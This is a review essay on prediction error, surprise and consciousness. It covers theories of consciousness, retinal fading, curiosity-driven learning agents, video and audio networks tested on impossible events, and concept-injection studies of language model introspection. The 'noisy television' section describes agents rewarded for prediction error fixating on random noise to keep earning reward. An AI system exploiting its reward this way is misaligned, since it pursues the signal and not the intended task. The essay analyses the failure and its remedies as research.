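Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that unlimited associative learning would show that an animal is conscious. Simple conditioning wouldn't show this, because even animals with very small nervous systems can learn that one stimulus predicts another. An animal capable of unlimited associative learning can learn about new combinations of features or actions, connect a cue with an outcome that comes after a gap, build new associations on old ones, and revise the value it gives to things. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that such learning needs a set of capacities that together amount to minimal consciousness, including binding features into a whole and holding information over time.

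On this view, an error signal would be evidence of consciousness only in a system that could learn from it in this open-ended way. The system would not have to notice each error. The finding that people learned letter sequences they couldn't report is consistent with this view, because they saw the letters. Evidence that people could learn in all of these ways about stimuli they never consciously perceived would count seriously against it.

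Van De Poll and van Swinderen (2021), in *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, also take an evolutionary approach to consciousness. They argue that a brain that eliminated surprise could no longer improve its predictions. This is a good reason for a brain to keep detecting errors, but it applies equally to an unconscious brain.

Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel proposed in 2025 that conscious vision evolved when animals moved from water to land, where they could see much further. Seeing a predator from far away gives an animal time to plan, but an animal that imagines possible futures has to distinguish them from what it is really seeing. Fleming and Michel think conscious vision does this "reality monitoring" and is too slow to guide immediate action. Their theory is not about surprise, but it suggests a possible use for conscious surprise. A driver could brake for a deer before she is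 conscious of it, then use that experience to change her route or to expect more deer.

Arstila and Railo, in *Too slow to see?*, reply that conscious perception can arise about 200 milliseconds after a stimulus, early enough to guide behaviour. Browning and Veit (2026) accept that consciousness is linked to slow decisions but, partly because of what aquatic animals can sense, they suspect it is older than life on land. The most direct evidence against the planning account would be a case in which someone flexibly changed her plans after a violation of expectation she had never consciously seen.

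Herzog and Doerig raise a more general objection in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, where they argue that a system could carry out all the functions Fleming and Michel describe without consciousness. The same objection applies to comparing, broadcasting and learning. Solms is the exception because he claims that feeling is a function that cannot run without experience, but his critics would dispute that claim.

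### Do predictable things leave awareness?

Striking evidence for Schrödinger's and Baars's idea comes from images that stay still on the retina. The eyes normally make tiny movements even when a person stares at one point. According to *Microsaccades restore the visibility of minute foveal targets*, several groups found in the 1950s that stationary objects fade from view without these movements. Baars describes a 1960 experiment in which Pritchard, Heron and Hebb attached a tiny projector to a contact lens, so that the picture moved with the eye. The picture faded within seconds. Other researchers track the eye and shift the display to match, and *Neuronal control of fixation and fixational eye movements* reports that the image can disappear completely. Baars concludes that vision, like smell and touch, fades when its input doesn't change, and that it seems to be an exception only because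 our eyes never stop moving.

But the picture on the contact lens was constant as well as predictable. *Stimulus-dependent delay of perceptual filling-in by microsaccades* attributes the fading of boundaries during steady gaze to neural adaptation, which needs no prediction. An image that changed regularly, such as stripes that reversed once a second, would help to test the two explanations. If predictability causes the fading, the stripes should disappear once the viewer has learned the rhythm, but if adaptation causes it, they should stay visible. Everyday experience favours adaptation, since people don't stop seeing a light because it flashes regularly. Baars cites a man who fell asleep with his eyes open in front of bright lights that flashed in time to loud music, but sleep removes awareness of nearly everything, so this is little evidence about the effect of regular flashing.

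Baars replies with an argument from the physiologist Evgeny Sokolov. An animal that has stopped reacting to a repeated stimulus will react again if any feature of it changes. Its nervous system must therefore have kept a representation of the old stimulus, and Baars infers that fading is a sign of learning rather than fatigue. But adaptation could also explain the renewed reaction, as it could explain part of the response to the moving dots. A reaction when the stimulus fails to appear is better evidence for a stored expectation. Even then, an animal that no longer reacts to a sound may still hear it.

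Defenders of predictive processing have a reason to attribute an image's fading to adaptation rather than to perfect prediction. If experience is the brain's winning hypothesis, a perfectly predicted image should stay in view, because no error remains to overturn that hypothesis. Adaptation would remove the evidence for the image, so the hypothesis that nothing is there could win.

### Expected sights and unnoticed errors

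People also remain conscious of many things they expect, such as their own front door, and expected pictures can reach awareness faster than unexpected ones. Baars replies that hardly anything is completely predictable, since each eye movement brings new input. He argues that chronic pain stays conscious because it matters to the person's goals, and that a familiar stimulus can become informative again when the person interprets it differently. He adds in *Why Consciousness Seeks Information* that people look for something new before the old thing has had time to fade from awareness.

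Each reply is plausible, but together they could fit almost any result. Whenever a familiar thing stays conscious, Baars can point to some remaining uncertainty or goal. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure a person's uncertainty first and then predict what she will be aware of. Baars does say that more informative events are more likely to be conscious, which fits poorly with the finding that expected pictures enter awareness faster. He could respond that a barely visible picture needs context before anyone can see it, as the Dalmatian picture does.

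Some apparent fading may also be inattention. A reader who hasn't been thinking about her chair feels its pressure as soon as someone mentions it. She may have had no experience of the pressure before, or she may have had one without attending to it. Asking her can't settle which, because the question directs her attention to the chair. The first possibility would support Baars, while the second would mean that predictable things become unavailable for report and reasoning but may remain phenomenally conscious.

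The brain responded to changes in moving dots that people didn't see, and to improbable letters whose odds they couldn't report. This counts against the view that a prediction error is enough for noticing, but hardly any of these theories needs that view. A defender of the global workspace can say that the error never reached the workspace, and a higher-order theorist can say that the brain never represented it as an error. Both replies are reasonable if researchers can check for the missing step separately, but circular if the only evidence for its absence is that the person noticed nothing.

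A more useful difference between the theories is what they require of a system besides the prediction error. In the table, self-monitoring means that the system represents that its own prediction failed. Most theories do not address this case directly, so many entries are inferences from their main claims.

| Theory | Error signal without self-monitoring | Error signal with self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|
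| Consciousness as learning | Conscious while the system is still learning from it | No difference |
| Gray's comparator | Can change what an already conscious system is conscious of | No essential difference |
| Global workspace | The event is conscious if the workspace broadcasts it, but the violation may go unnoticed | Noticed if the workspace also broadcasts the failure |
| Higher-order theories | Unnoticed, however large | Noticed, if the representation is of the right kind |
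| Predictive processing | Unfelt unless it changes the winning hypothesis | Noticed if the failure becomes part of the winning hypothesis |
| Felt uncertainty | Felt if it makes meeting a priority need less certain | Felt on the same condition |
| Unlimited associative learning | A sign of consciousness only if the system's learning is open-ended | The same condition applies |
| Reality monitoring | Can guide fast reactions unconsciously | Not enough unless the system also tells perception from imagination |

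## What does a curiosity-driven machine compute when it is "surprised"?

Researchers can read a prediction error directly from a computer program, because the code calculates it, but in people they have to infer it from pupil size, scalp voltages or a model of how the person learns. Programs that learn from prediction errors can therefore help show whether the signs of surprise that psychologists look for in people require anything more than the error.

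Many of these programs are reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. If a game gives a reward only at the exit of a maze, an agent that moves at random may never earn it and so never learn. Designers address this scarcity by adding an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself, for instance when it encounters something it failed to predict.

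### The curiosity loop

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built an influential agent of this kind. At each step it receives a picture of the game and chooses an action, and a neural network called the forward model predicts what will come next. The game moves on, and the program compares the prediction with the outcome. The difference becomes the agent's reward:

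r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the next state of the game, φ(s′) is a list of numbers describing its features, φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale. The squared double bars mean that the program squares each difference and adds the results. If the model predicted 0.2 and 0.9 for two features and the actual values were both 0.5, the squared differences are 0.09 and 0.16. With η = 1, the reward is half their sum, or 0.125.

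The program then uses the error in two opposite ways. It adjusts the forward model to make the same error smaller next time, and it adjusts the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, to make the rewards that come from such errors more frequent. Once the model has learned to predict a corridor, the corridor no longer yields a reward and the agent goes elsewhere. An agent trained this way, with no reward from the game, got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*.

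The loop computes an error signal and uses it for learning, but it has no step in which the agent represents that it was wrong. The program does not use the error signal again after making its two updates.

### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of agents that earn reward for errors is that they can keep earning it from random events. Suppose the agent's maze contains a television that shows a fair coin flip every second. Each flip has a surprisal of 1 bit, however long the agent watches. If the program codes heads as 1 and tails as 0, its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. Suppose the maze also contains a room that the agent can learn, where the error starts at 1 and halves with each visit.

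| Visit | Error in the room | Error at the television | Drop in error after visiting the room | Drop in error after watching the television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 |

From the fourth visit on, the television gives a larger reward than the room, so an agent that seeks errors stays in front of it permanently. A person would soon be bored, probably because her Bayesian surprise shrinks, as it does when she watches static. If her beliefs rest only on the coin flips she has seen, and half of those were heads, another flip changes her beliefs by less than 0.1 bits after ten flips and less than 0.001 bits after a thousand.

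Pathak and colleagues knew of this problem and gave the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze, which it could never predict pixel by pixel. They addressed it by carefully choosing the features the agent has to predict. A second network learns these features by inferring, from two successive states, which action the agent took in between. The positions of the leaves don't help with this, so training doesn't lead the network to represent them, and the agent gets no reward for errors in predicting them.

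This protects the agent from noise unrelated to its actions. But Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, point out that an agent may have a remote control that switches the noise on. The picture then carries information about the agent's action, which makes it useful for the network to represent.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991. The same year, he suggested a more general remedy, which was to reward learning progress, the drop in error after the model has learned from an event. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reconstructs both ideas and reports that where some events are very noisy, an agent rewarded for prediction error does no better than one that acts at random. In the table, progress at the television is zero from the start, so an agent rewarded for progress stays with the room as long as it has something to learn there.

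The difficulty is to measure progress. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a practical way to do it. Hou and colleagues use two networks. One predicts what the agent will observe next. The other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the difference:

reward = expected log error before the update − log error now

Because of the logarithm, halving the error earns the same reward whether the error was large or small. At the television, the expected and actual errors are equal, so the reward is zero. In noisy versions of a 3D maze and of Atari games, the method explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games than rival methods.

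Hou and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when Bayesian surprise is zero. They describe the reward as rising with Bayesian surprise, but the theorem shows only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of Bayesian surprise, so a large reward could still accompany a small change in belief.

They took the idea from a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people keep track of their own learning progress as they explore. If so, to get bored with the coin flips, a person, like the program, needs both an error signal and some estimate of how well she used to predict. The program's second network supplies this estimate, which makes it a rudimentary form of self-monitoring, although it affects only the reward.

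### Language-model agents and robot memory

Designers now want curiosity in agents that use language models to run code, search the web or plan experiments. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that most of these agents lack curiosity. The language model stays fixed while the agent works. Sampling its outputs more randomly makes the agent's actions more varied but doesn't improve its predictions of how the world will respond.

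Amayuelas and colleagues would call an agent curious only if it predicts the effects of its actions, improves those predictions during the task, chooses actions to improve them, and keeps the improvement after the original observations have dropped out of its input. They propose a behavioural test for each condition. To test whether an agent acts to learn, for example, researchers would offer it actions that are about equally useful for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. They would then switch off the intrinsic reward and check that the preference disappears.

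Some methods that their designers describe as curiosity-driven fail these conditions because they measure the wrong thing. One of them rewards a model for giving answers to which it assigns low probability. This is a form of surprisal, but it concerns the model's own words, so no observation of the world can prove it wrong. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) comes closer to the older idea. It uses an agent that handles both pictures and text, and rewards the agent when its prediction doesn't match what it then observes.

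Amayuelas and colleagues discuss AutoDiscovery, a data-analysis system that uses Bayesian surprise. It records how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment, and looks for experiments that produce large shifts in that belief. Another system, WorldLLM, uses hypotheses written in plain language to predict what will happen. Rewarding raw prediction error worked best in WorldLLM. Rewarding learning progress, though better in principle, did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

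The claim that a fixed model doesn't learn is disputable, because a language model's predictions often improve as its input grows, even though none of its internal settings change. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that this improvement may satisfy their first two conditions. But they reply that it doesn't guide what the agent investigates next, and that it is lost when the text that produced it is removed.

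Prediction errors can also determine what a robot remembers. In *Worth Remembering*, Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026) added a filter based on these errors to a robot's memory system. A network trained on video turns the latest 64 frames into a list of 1,024 numbers. The program measures how far each number is from its recent average, relative to how much it usually varies. When the average of these deviations peaks above a threshold, the robot stores a short clip. This happened about 1.3 times a minute, so the robot kept 1.7% of the frames.

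A language model then answered questions about seven long recordings, such as the colour of the hat worn by someone who opened a door. It got 79.6% right with clips chosen by surprise, 76.1% with the same number of clips taken at regular or random moments, and 71.1% with no clips. The advantage over random clips is modest, but the robot also made smaller errors about where and when things happened. The experiment can't show which kind of surprise makes an event worth storing, because surprisal and Bayesian surprise rise and fall together in the simple statistical model that Gorlo and colleagues use.

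This filter resembles a global workspace in one respect, since unexpected events become available for report and reasoning while most ordinary ones do not. But the language model receives the pictures in the clip, not the surprise score. The program stores the score with the clip but retrieves clips by content, place or time. The robot can therefore report that someone opened a door even though its language model has no information that the event was unexpected.

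### Impossible events on video

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at this event than at a matching possible one, psychologists infer that it violated an expectation. Computer scientists have borrowed the test and replaced looking time with prediction error.

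*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network developed by Meta. V-JEPA trains on ordinary videos with parts hidden, and learns to predict a compressed description of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. It also learns how to form that description. The researchers had the network predict the next frames of two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured how far each prediction was from what followed. They counted the network as correct if the error was larger for the impossible video.

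By this measure, V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys and on 66% and 62% in two other collections. Chance is 50%, and untrained networks of the same design stayed close to it. On a separate set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online, and both did worse when the impossible event happened out of sight. But V-JEPA was near chance on events that depend on how objects interact, such as collisions. For each kind of event, Garrido and colleagues used the video length that gave the best score. They did this for every network they compared, so the ranking is fair, but the scores are somewhat inflated.

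Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested three versions of V-JEPA and one rival network on IntPhys 2, a harder test with moving cameras, shifting shadows and more natural obstructions. The networks scored between 50% and 54%, while people in an earlier study scored 96%. One of the V-JEPA versions, which Garrido and colleagues had trained on only 128 hours of video, had scored above 70% on every kind of event they considered in the original IntPhys. In the examples that Su and colleagues plotted, the error rose and fell in almost the same way during the possible and the impossible video. The verdict then depends on a small difference in average error, which noise can easily produce.

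In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller world model that predicts the effects of an agent's actions. In three simulated environments, they either moved an object instantly to a random place or suddenly changed its colour. The model's prediction error rose significantly when an object moved (p < 0.01 in all three) but not when one changed colour. Maes and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. The result also shows that such an error can be very different from human surprise, since a person who saw a block turn from red to blue would notice. A network that learns to predict movement may not need to represent colour, and if it doesn't, a change of colour can't raise its error.

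All these tests reduce a video to one or a few numbers, so a high average error may come from anywhere in the picture. A viewer who notices that a ball has vanished, by contrast, can point to where it should have been. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) therefore marked where and when the two videos in each pair began to differ, and compared the error there with the error over the whole picture.

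They did this for 150 pairs, using a V-JEPA model partway through training on videos from cameras that infants and young children wore on their heads. Both measures identified the impossible video in 47 pairs and neither did in 60. The local measure alone was right in 24 and the overall measure alone in 19, so the two disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs. This is weak evidence about capable models, because this model was right on only 44% of the pairs by the overall measure and 47% by the local one, and two measures that are close to guessing will often disagree. The measures agreed on about 89% of the pairs by the end of training, but also before training began.

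In another of Xu and Cai's comparisons, a model trained on a different set of infant videos identified about 80% of the objects that moved in impossible jumps when they scored it on the whole picture, but only 54% when they scored it on the place where the jump happened. Most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the scene. For a larger model, limiting the scoring to that place raised the score from about 68% to 73%. In one pair of videos, three models had a larger error for the possible event than for the impossible one at the place where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suspect this was because the possible video contained a moving object there and the impossible one did not. When an object fails to appear, the network has little to predict incorrectly, even though the absence is what surprises a person.

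### The local-global test on a network

The local-global test is a stricter test of expectation because its critical violation can be a run of five identical tones. In people, the late response to this violation usually accompanies awareness of the rule. In *The detection of algebraic auditory structures emerges with self-supervised learning*, Orhan, Boubenec and King (2025) gave a version of the test to Wav2vec2, a network that learns by filling in missing pieces of sound.

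They first trained it on 900 hours of speech, music and everyday noises, then froze its settings for the test. They played it random tones, followed by several repetitions of one five-tone sequence and then a sequence with a different last tone. To measure surprise, they hid each tone in turn and calculated how badly the network filled the gap.

The error rose after both kinds of violation. The network responded to AAAAB when AAAAA was the usual sequence after training on the equivalent of about three weeks of sound, but it needed about three months to respond to AAAAA when AAAAB was the usual sequence. Networks trained only on speech never learned to detect such patterns, perhaps because speakers rarely repeat themselves exactly. Networks trained on music learned to do so faster than those trained on everyday noises.

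Using a related set of two-tone patterns, Orhan and colleagues tried to tell from the network's internal activity whether a tone broke the pattern. They could do this from the early layers for simple patterns, but only from deeper layers for complex ones. This resembles the order in the brain, where responses to local changes come before responses to the global rule.

The network has an advantage over any listener because its input holds a perfect copy of up to 20 seconds of sound. A person has to keep the earlier sequences in mind, and a distracting task can prevent this. The network was also designed to use sounds from both before and after a gap, so Orhan and colleagues had to block the later sounds to make the test fair. They also chose which tone to hide, which directed the network to the right place. The result shows that a system can compute the violation of a global rule after learning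 only to fill gaps in sound, but it doesn't show that the human brain can do so without whatever makes a person aware of the rule.

### Sudden switches without an "Aha!"

Some people discover a hidden rule abruptly, and their performance jumps. *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) compared such jumps in 99 people and 99 very small networks.

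People saw a cloud of moving dots, pressed one of two keys, and learned from feedback which key was right. At first only the direction of movement mattered, and it was often hard to see. Later, without warning, the colour of the dots began to predict the answer too. Löwe and colleagues counted a person's switch to using colour as abrupt if their performance on the hardest trials rose more steeply than that of anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful. By this standard 49 people switched abruptly, on average 130 trials after colour became useful.

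Each network had one input for movement and one for colour. It multiplied each input by a weight and by a "gate", and added the results to choose an answer. After every trial, the program adjusted both weights and both gates slightly to reduce the error, with some random noise. It also pushed the gates towards zero, so that an input stayed excluded unless it proved useful. The program had no instruction to look for a new strategy, and the learning rule was the same before, during and after a switch. Yet 46 of the networks switched abruptly, after an average of 175 trials.

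Löwe and colleagues call the explanation "silent knowledge". While colour was useless, its gate stayed near zero, but noise gave some networks a large colour weight. This didn't affect their answers, because the weight was multiplied by the near-zero gate. The weight mattered once colour became useful, because the error opens the gate in proportion to the weight. Leaving out the noise, the published settings imply that the gate grows only if the weight times the error is more than about 0.32. The networks that later switched abruptly had an average colour weight of 1.2, so an error of 0.27 was enough. In the others the average weight was 0.4, so the error had to reach 0.8. As the gate opens, it makes the weight grow faster, and performance jumps.

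Löwe and colleagues tested this explanation by giving a new set of networks the larger weights from the start. The share that switched abruptly rose from 46% to 71%. This share also depended on the noise level, from 0% without noise to 100% with enough of it. The close match between 46 networks and 49 people is weaker evidence than it looks, since a different noise level would have given a different number. Löwe and colleagues had also set the learning rate to match people's average speed. The better evidence is that such a simple system can produce a long delay and a sudden jump at all.

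Among the human participants, too, an abrupt switch and awareness of the rule didn't always occur together. Of the 49 people who switched abruptly, 39 said afterwards that they had used colour and ten did not. Another 18 people said they had used colour but had not switched abruptly, making 57 who reported the rule. The questions came at the end, so some of the 18 may have worked out the rule late. Some of the ten may have misunderstood the question.

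### What the marks are evidence of

These systems produce what psychologists treat as signs of surprise or insight in people: a larger response to an impossible event, a response to a broken global rule, a sudden change of strategy. Their designers trained them to fill gaps, predict the next observation or choose the right key, not to notice anything. This might suggest that the signs can occur without noticing, and so are not evidence of it.

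The argument assumes that the systems notice nothing. Their training can't establish that, since the audio network learned to detect broken sequences without being trained to do so. The assumption is safe for the networks with two inputs, because they consist of four adjustable numbers, none of which represents how well the network is doing. Löwe and colleagues say that present-day machines clearly cannot have "Aha!" moments because they lack metacognitive awareness. That claim needs evidence for larger systems, and a theorist who ties consciousness to learning or to comparing input with prediction might reject it.

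Even if the assumption is right, the conclusion doesn't hold for people. A response is evidence of noticing if it is more common when people notice than when they don't. Suppose that 70% of listeners who are aware of a rule show a certain brain response to violations, compared with 5% of listeners who are not. Seeing the response then multiplies the odds that a listener is aware by 14. Finding a similar response in a network changes neither percentage, so the response would still be evidence of awareness in people.

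For a machine, nobody knows the two percentages. If training a network to predict is enough to produce the response whether or not the network notices anything, the factor is close to 1 and the response isn't evidence either way. Infants, animals and patients with brain injuries fall between machines and healthy people. A patient has a human brain, so what researchers have learned from healthy people probably applies to her, though less surely than to another healthy person. Infants' looking times are good evidence that infants have expectations. They are weaker evidence that infants notice a violation as a violation, because V-JEPA's errors can also separate possible from impossible events.

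The audio network casts doubt on one argument some researchers might make about people, that a response to the global rule is a sign of consciousness because the task seems too hard for an unconscious system. This argument differs from one based on experiments in which the response and consciousness go together. The network's perfect copy of the sounds does make the task easier, however.

Researchers also measure different things in people and in networks. A P3b or a wide pupil is a response of the person's own body. In the tests on V-JEPA and Wav2vec2, the researchers' software calculates the error by comparing the network's prediction with the outcome, and no part of the frozen network receives the result. The error is therefore more like the Rescorla-Wagner error that experimenters calculate for a participant than like the participant's response. The activity that Orhan and colleagues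 decoded from inside the audio network is a closer counterpart to a brain response. In the curiosity-driven agents, the error does change later behaviour, but this is evidence that the agent learned, not that it noticed anything.

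## Have artificial agents been tested for noticing or feeling surprise?

In the curiosity-driven agents, no part of the program represents that a prediction was wrong. Experiments on some newer systems test abilities that noticing or feeling surprise would seem to require. One agent has a component that monitors its own state, some language models can report that something inside them is unusual, and another agent acts on uncertainty about its own needs. None of these experiments violated an agent's expectation about the world and then checked whether it noticed, so they bear on the question only indirectly.

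### An agent without its self-model

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained small agents to identify a cue and bet on their answer. An agent moves around a grid, meets a noisy cue of one of two types, and goes to one of two places to indicate its type. On half the trials, it also outputs its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. A number above 0.5 counts as a bet, which gains a point if the answer is right and loses one if it is wrong. A lower number leaves the score unchanged.

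The design combines two theories of consciousness. Following global workspace theory, the agent keeps information in a workspace of four memory slots and broadcasts their contents to the network that chooses its actions. Following higher-order theories, a second network, the self-model, monitors the agent. Its inputs are the broadcast, the agent's memory of recent events, the strength of each action the agent is considering, and two measures of uncertainty, but not the view of the grid. The self-model turns these 89 numbers into a summary, and the confidence output is computed from that summary alone. The network that chooses actions gets its input directly from the workspace, without going through the self-model.

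The agents learned by copying a program that always gave the right action. Phua also trained the confidence output directly by comparing it with whether the agent's intended answer was right.

After training, Phua replaced the self-model's summary with zeros and tested the same agents again. Across 20 agents, accuracy hardly changed (88.5% with the self-model, 88.2% without it), but the average type-2 AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50, meaning that the agents' confidence no longer distinguished their correct responses from their incorrect ones.

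Phua compares this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but do better than chance when asked to guess what is there. They can use visual information without the awareness that would normally let them judge their own answers.

Some control analyses tested what the confidence output depended on. Filling the summary with noise, or shuffling its values, also reduced the type-2 AUROC to about 0.5 (chance level), so activity in the self-model was not enough without the right content. Emptying the workspace had the same effect (0.49), because the self-model was intact but had nothing to monitor.

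However, the main result follows from how the agents were wired. With its only input set to zero, the confidence output gives nearly the same number on every trial and cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, so its score was at chance in all 20 agents. Accuracy could hardly fall, because the actions never depended on the self-model. The experiment therefore shows that a program can answer well without useful confidence, but not that useful confidence requires a self-model. To test that, a researcher would have to train a second confidence output that reads the workspace directly and see whether it does worse.

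The comparison with blindsight is also loose. The damaged agents gave a confidence of about 0.54, just above the threshold for betting, so they would have bet on nearly every trial, whereas we would expect someone who says she sees nothing to decline. The cue was still in the workspace, so according to global workspace theory the agent had the kind of access that blindsight patients are thought to lack. The damage resembles blindsight only if a higher-order theory is right about what those patients have lost.

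Phua says that the agents are not conscious and that the claims concern only access consciousness. It is reasonable to think such small programs are not conscious, but the study assumes this, since none of its results could have shown that they were. A higher-order theorist who accepts the assumption has to explain what the self-model's summary lacks.

The experiment also measured the agent's confidence in its answers rather than whether the agent noticed a violated expectation. Surprise at a mistake depends on confidence, so an agent that is equally confident every time has no basis for being more surprised by one mistake than by another. But Phua removed the self-model only after training, so the study can't show whether an agent without one would keep learning from its errors.

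It is also unclear what the self-model does for the agent apart from producing confidence. Phua suggests that it provides quality control. In a second task, adding noise to the workspace at 4% of the signal's size cut the accuracy of agents without a self-model from 100% to 75%. Agents trained with one stayed above 80% even when the noise was half the size of the signal. However, these agents remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off, so the protection did not depend on self-monitoring during the test.

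### Planting a thought in a language model

Asking a language model whether it notices something gives poor evidence by itself, because the model learned from text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a way to check the model's answers against a fact about its internal state.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each producing long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for similar requests about other words. The resulting pattern roughly represents bread. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network and asked whether it detected one. On some trials,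 Lindsey added such a pattern to the model's activations.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The report had to come first because a model that has already written about bread could infer from its own text that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection used the most effective layer and strength. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its success.

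In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm. The pattern had influenced what the model wrote without leading to a correct report, much as people can respond faster to a sequence they cannot describe. In another failed trial, the model denied an injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported that something was odd.

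The model also depended heavily on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

### Something is wrong, but what?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. They argue that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, regardless of the injected concept.

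The timing fits this explanation. The model often reported an injection in its first word. Wrong guesses about the concept came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, the model detected it almost as often but mentioned the concept much less at the later layers. They conclude that the model first detects an injection as a disturbance and names the right concept later because the injection keeps pushing it to write about that concept.

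*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes a version of the test for models that also process pictures, in which the model must report the concept as a thought and not as something in the picture. This resembles the reality monitoring that Fleming and Michel associate with conscious vision. In 34.7% of trials, Gemma-3-27B detected and named the concept without reporting it as visible.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
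|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–54%, depending on layer | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4–32%, depending on layer | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (*Did I See It or Think It?*) | 61% | 3% | None |
| Gemma-3-27B (*Did I See It or Think It?*) | At least 35% | About 35% | 3 of 972 |

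The false-alarm rates of zero are uncertain, since a model that gave false alarms on nearly 10% of trials could still give none in 30. More seriously, an injection may make a model agree to strange claims about minds in particular. At one setting, Qwen3-235B reported on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore base their main conclusion on the layers where the model reported an injection in itself clearly more often than it made any of these other claims.

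### How the report comes about

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces Gemma-3-27B's detection of injected patterns to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can isolate and alter. "Gate" features favour the answer "No" and are active by default. "Evidence carriers" respond to an injected pattern and suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from an injected trial into a normal one, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25% of the time.

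Some features that favour "Yes" respond to interjections of surprise in informal text, but they do not appear to be the source of the model's report. Resetting the features that most favoured "Yes" made no meaningful difference to detection.

The ability comes from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before the model had learned to act as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, whose training stages are public, injections made a useful difference to its reports only after training on such pairs. Training on good examples alone did not have this effect.

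A trained model may detect much that it never reports. The researchers removed the internal pattern that leads Gemma to refuse requests, suspecting that it also leads the model to deny having thoughts. With a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. In signal detection theory, if the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, the rates after the removal correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. With the same sensitivity and a stricter criterion, a model that detected 10.8% of injections would give false alarms on only about 0.1% of normal trials, which an experimenter would probably record as zero. The change could therefore be entirely in how readily the model reports what it detects, just as cautious people may notice a swapped photograph but not mention it.

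Training can also improve detection itself. The researchers added a small, fixed adjustment to the network and trained it on injections of 400 concepts. Detection rose by 75 percentage points on 100 other concepts, with no false alarms. A laxer criterion cannot explain this, because with a d′ of 1.8, a detection rate of 75% would produce false alarms on roughly 13% of normal trials.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, used a test that a model could not pass just by tending to answer yes. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the place or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right place on 44% to 66% of injected trials, where chance is 10%. Injecting random patterns of the same size did not help the models find the place, so the size of the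 disturbance was not enough by itself.

One set of components inside the models influenced whether the models reported a change, and one or two others helped select the place they reported. Zou and colleagues copied the first set from a trial with an injection in one place and the others from a trial with an injection elsewhere. The models' answers usually matched the injection's place in the second trial.

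These scores are probably higher than the models would achieve on ordinary concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in a preliminary test. The models also named a place 11% to 37% of the time when nothing had been injected. But locating a disturbance is an advance on the video networks whose errors were often largest in the wrong part of the picture.

### The reality check

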